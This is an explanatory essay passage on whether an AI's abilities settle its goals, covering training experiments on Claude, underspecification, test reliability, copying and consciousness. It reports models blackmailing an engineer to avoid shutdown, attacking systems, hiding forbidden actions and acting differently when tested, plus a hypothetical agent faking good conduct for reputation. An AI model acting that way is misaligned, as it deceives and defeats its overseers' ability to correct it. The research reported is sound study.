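Trust is a harder case. Suppose a woman can lend a robot £100, which the robot can turn into £300. It promises to give her £150 but could keep everything, and they will never meet again. If it wants only money, it will keep the £300. She expects this, so she doesn't lend, and the robot gets nothing. A robot that wanted to keep its promises for their own sake, and could prove it, would get £150. Bostrom gives this as a reason why an agent might change its own final goals. If other agents can check what it wants, it may gain by coming to value its commitments. The economist Robert Frank argued in 1988 that emotions such as guilt similarly help people make believable promises, aided by signs that are hard to fake, such as blushing.

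So a social problem can favour a particular value if others can see an agent's goals. People can't see one another's goals reliably. They judge by faces, reputations and past conduct, so an agent that expects to need a good reputation can behave well for years without caring about anyone. The value that the example favours is also narrow, because a robot could honour every contract it signs and be indifferent to everything its contracts don't mention.

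Limited computing power may be another reason for a mind to care about others. An agent that only pretends to care has to work out each time whether kindness will benefit it and whether anyone is watching, while an agent that is kind can skip this calculation. If the calculation takes enough computing power, caring could be the more efficient way to solve social problems, much as adding with a rule takes less memory than storing every sum. This is a plausible account of why people care, but it gives much less assurance about a machine with enough computing power to do the calculation.

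A list of human abilities includes only what a mind can do. Adding a problem such as treating people well when nobody will ever find out would make caring, or something very like it, a requirement, but that problem tests what a mind chooses to do.

### How far training shapes goals

If the list of problems leaves goals open, training has to settle them, and recent experiments on language models show it doing so unevenly. In 2025 Anthropic reported that models from several companies sometimes behaved very badly in invented dilemmas. Some, for example, blackmailed an engineer who was about to shut them down. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, tried several ways of training this behaviour out of an older model, Claude Sonnet 4. They measured how often it misbehaved in three kinds of dilemma:

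| Extra training | Amount (millions of tokens) | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 22% |
| Examples of an AI behaving well in similar dilemmas | 30 | 15% |
| Similar examples in which the AI also reasons about its values | about 30 | 3% |
| More of the same | 85 | 1% |
| Advice to people who face dilemmas of their own | 3 | about 1% |

Training on the advice worked as well as training on the largest set of examples, with about one twenty-eighth of the text, even though the advice was always about a dilemma that a person faced. It also gave the best results on a separate audit of the model's behaviour, whereas training on dilemmas like those in the test did little to improve those results. The content of the advice mattered, since misbehaviour rose to 19 per cent when the researchers left out a step in which Claude rewrote each piece of advice to fit its constitution (Anthropic's statement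 of how Claude should act and why).

In another experiment, documents about the constitution and stories about AIs behaving well cut the rate of blackmail from 65 to 19 per cent, although the stories didn't mention blackmail. Kutasov and colleagues think the model had been treating the test as the start of a dramatic story and continuing it with what it had learned about AIs from human text, including science fiction. Human writing may therefore pass on both human values and many stories about machines that turn on their makers. In one of the dilemmas, the model also behaved worse when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude, so some of its good behaviour may belong to a character rather than to the whole system.

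These experiments bear on whether abilities fix goals. The versions of Claude Sonnet 4 began with the same abilities, and there was no obvious reason for a little extra text about how to behave to change those abilities much. Yet the versions behaved very differently under temptation. This evidence is limited, because behaviour in a few invented dilemmas isn't the same as a goal. The versions also lie close together in the space of minds, but that strengthens the case that abilities don't fix goals, since minds with less in common could presumably differ more.

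Kutasov and colleagues present their results as a success for training that teaches reasons. Seven months later, *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) gave a more pessimistic view. Jack Lindsey, who studies what happens inside Anthropic's models, wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Both accounts can be true if some methods carry over to new situations and many don't. Lindsey's claim is a general judgement rather than an experimental result, but it draws on more recent models, some of which had attacked real computer systems or tried to hide forbidden actions.

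Lindsey also reports that newer models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, which makes it harder to tell what they are trying to do. Another weakness of tests is that a model may notice it is taking one. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes a study of models that often reason about how a test works. These models respected warnings more often in ordinary use than in comparable tests, although one might expect them to behave better when they think someone is checking. Models with better test scores still tended to behave better in ordinary use, so the tests helped show which models to trust more, though not exactly how much to trust them.

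### Equal scores, different behaviour elsewhere

Differences in goals are one case of what Alexander D'Amour and colleagues called underspecification in a 2020 paper. A training method is underspecified if it can produce many models that do equally well on the usual tests but behave differently in other conditions. Accidents, such as the random numbers a network starts from, then determine which model the developers get.

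One of their examples is a simple model of an epidemic, with one number for how quickly people infect each other and another for how long they stay infectious. Early in an epidemic, researchers can learn little more from the data than how fast cases are growing. Growth of about 10 per cent a day fits a disease in which each patient infects 0.3 people a day for five days as well as it fits one in which each patient infects 0.15 people a day for 20 days. About 6 per cent of the population are ill at the peak of the first epidemic and about 30 per cent at the peak of the second, and a health minister could not learn which to expect from a more careful fit to the early data.

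D'Amour and colleagues found that neural networks can perform about equally well on familiar kinds of images but differ more on unfamiliar ones. Copies of an image network that differed only in their random starting points had nearly identical scores on ordinary photographs, but their scores varied much more on pixelated ones. Networks trained to detect eye disease in medical photographs performed about equally well on images from familiar kinds of camera, but their performance varied more from one network to another on images from a kind that was absent from their training.

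Today's models are far larger and learn from far more varied data, so we may learn little about them from these particular failures. But the same reasoning still applies, because it rests on the rule from the theorems about capable agents that nothing forces a mind to make distinctions its tests don't cover. In a recent example, after training on dilemmas like those in the test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 almost never resorted to blackmail, and neither did the later Claude Opus 4.5. But Kutasov and colleagues found that in situations unlike Sonnet 4.5's training, it misbehaved far more often than Opus 4.5 did.

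Developers can respond by adding tests, but people face an unlimited number of situations, so any list of human problems covers only a sample of them.

Even on the tested problems, a system that answers correctly once may fail on the next attempt. Kelly and colleagues (2026), a group of Google researchers, examined this in *Humanity's First Exam*, a set of 544 questions that are easy for people. One sample question, in Google's *We’re launching Humanity’s First Exam and a Kaggle hackathon*, shows a neon sign and asks for the colour of the third letter in each word. The five best of 18 models answered 96 to 98 per cent of the questions correctly on a single try. Their average fell to 86 per cent when they had to be right consistently, over repeated tries and slightly different versions of a question.

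If a model always fails the same 3 per cent of questions, its score stays at 97 per cent when the questions are repeated. If it instead has a 3 per cent chance of getting any question wrong on each attempt, it will answer a question correctly five times in a row only about 86 per cent of the time. This matches the real exam's result only by coincidence, because the exam mixes repeats with variants. Since the models' scores fell, at least some of their mistakes must have been on questions that they could also answer.

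Visual perception accounted for 73 per cent of the wrong answers on Kelly and colleagues' exam, and extra reasoning helped much less with perception than with text. They argue that most benchmarks measure a model's best performance and hide its worst. They built the exam from questions that some model had already failed, so it probably overstates how often models fail at easy things. It still shows that a model can be excellent at mathematics but unreliable at reading a sign, which would be very strange in a person with normal eyesight.

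A stricter pass mark that requires machines to be as reliable as people can remove this freedom, though developers would still have to choose how many tries and which variants to count. Google says leading models improved a good deal on these questions over the previous six months, so this difference in reliability between models and people may be shrinking.

### Abilities beyond the human range

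The bar for human-level AGI is only a minimum. If the bar is median human performance on each of ten faculties, one qualifying machine might match the median on all ten, while another beats everyone alive on nine and only matches the median on the tenth. The list of problems neither requires nor limits superhuman skills, though some are almost unavoidable in practice, since any computer that can run a human-level mind can also do arithmetic much faster than people.

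Such minds can also differ in speed. A time limit on a test sets only a minimum speed, so a machine that thinks a thousand times faster than a person would pass too. It could do a forty-year career's worth of thinking in about two weeks, though its experiments and its meetings with people would take as long as ever.

A faster machine can also use methods that are too slow for people. Suppose a problem has a trillion candidate solutions. Someone who checked one a second would need about 32,000 years, so people have to find a cleverer way. A computer that checks a billion a second can try them all in about 17 minutes. In the earlier examples, crude mechanisms failed largely because they needed too much time or memory. A fast enough machine could use some of those mechanisms, though in some problems the number of candidates grows too quickly for any computer to check them all.

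Software can copy itself, and solving the problems a single mind faces neither requires nor rules out this ability. Bostrom expects that advanced software agents could make exact duplicates of themselves, exchange memories and download skills. He suggests that a population of them might be less like a society of separate people than a "functional soup", where it makes more sense to track goals than individuals. Such an agent might also care little whether any one copy survived, as long as something with its goals carried on.

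Adding more copies of a mind doesn't necessarily improve judgement. If five people each have a 10 per cent chance of getting a question wrong, independently of one another, a majority of them will be wrong less than 1 per cent of the time. Five identical copies that reason the same way will all make the same mistake, so their majority will be wrong 10 per cent of the time. Developers can make the copies less likely to share mistakes by giving them different information or letting chance affect their reasoning. Two minds with the same score on every individual test might therefore differ a great deal in what a thousand copies of each could achieve.

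Memory differs from the other two because having too much of it could make a mind worse at some problems. A mind has to remember at least what people remember, and one that forgot nothing would pass any test of recall. But it might do worse elsewhere if it struggled to find the one useful memory among millions of irrelevant ones. People forget most of what happens to them, which may partly help them recall what matters. A list that includes quick and sensible use of memory therefore somewhat limits how a mind can organise what it stores, but it doesn't set a maximum amount.

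### Consciousness

A mind is conscious if there is something it is like to be that mind, as there is something it is like to taste coffee. Philosophers and scientists disagree about whether solving problems has anything to do with consciousness.

One argument for a connection between problem-solving and consciousness starts from the psychologist Bernard Baars's 1988 global workspace theory. In this theory, information becomes conscious when a mind makes it available to many specialised parts at once, including those for speech, memory and planning. Someone who sees a cup fall can describe it, remember it and decide to fetch a broom. If handling new problems flexibly requires such a mechanism, and the mechanism is enough for consciousness, then every mind that solves all human problems is conscious.

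The neuroscientist Giulio Tononi's integrated information theory leads to the opposite conclusion. It identifies consciousness with the way a system's physical parts affect one another, regardless of what problems the system solves. On this theory, a conventional computer could perfectly simulate a human brain, giving the same answers to every question, and have almost no consciousness, because its circuits are connected quite differently from neurons. Tests of ability can't settle whether the machine is conscious, since it would pass them on either theory.
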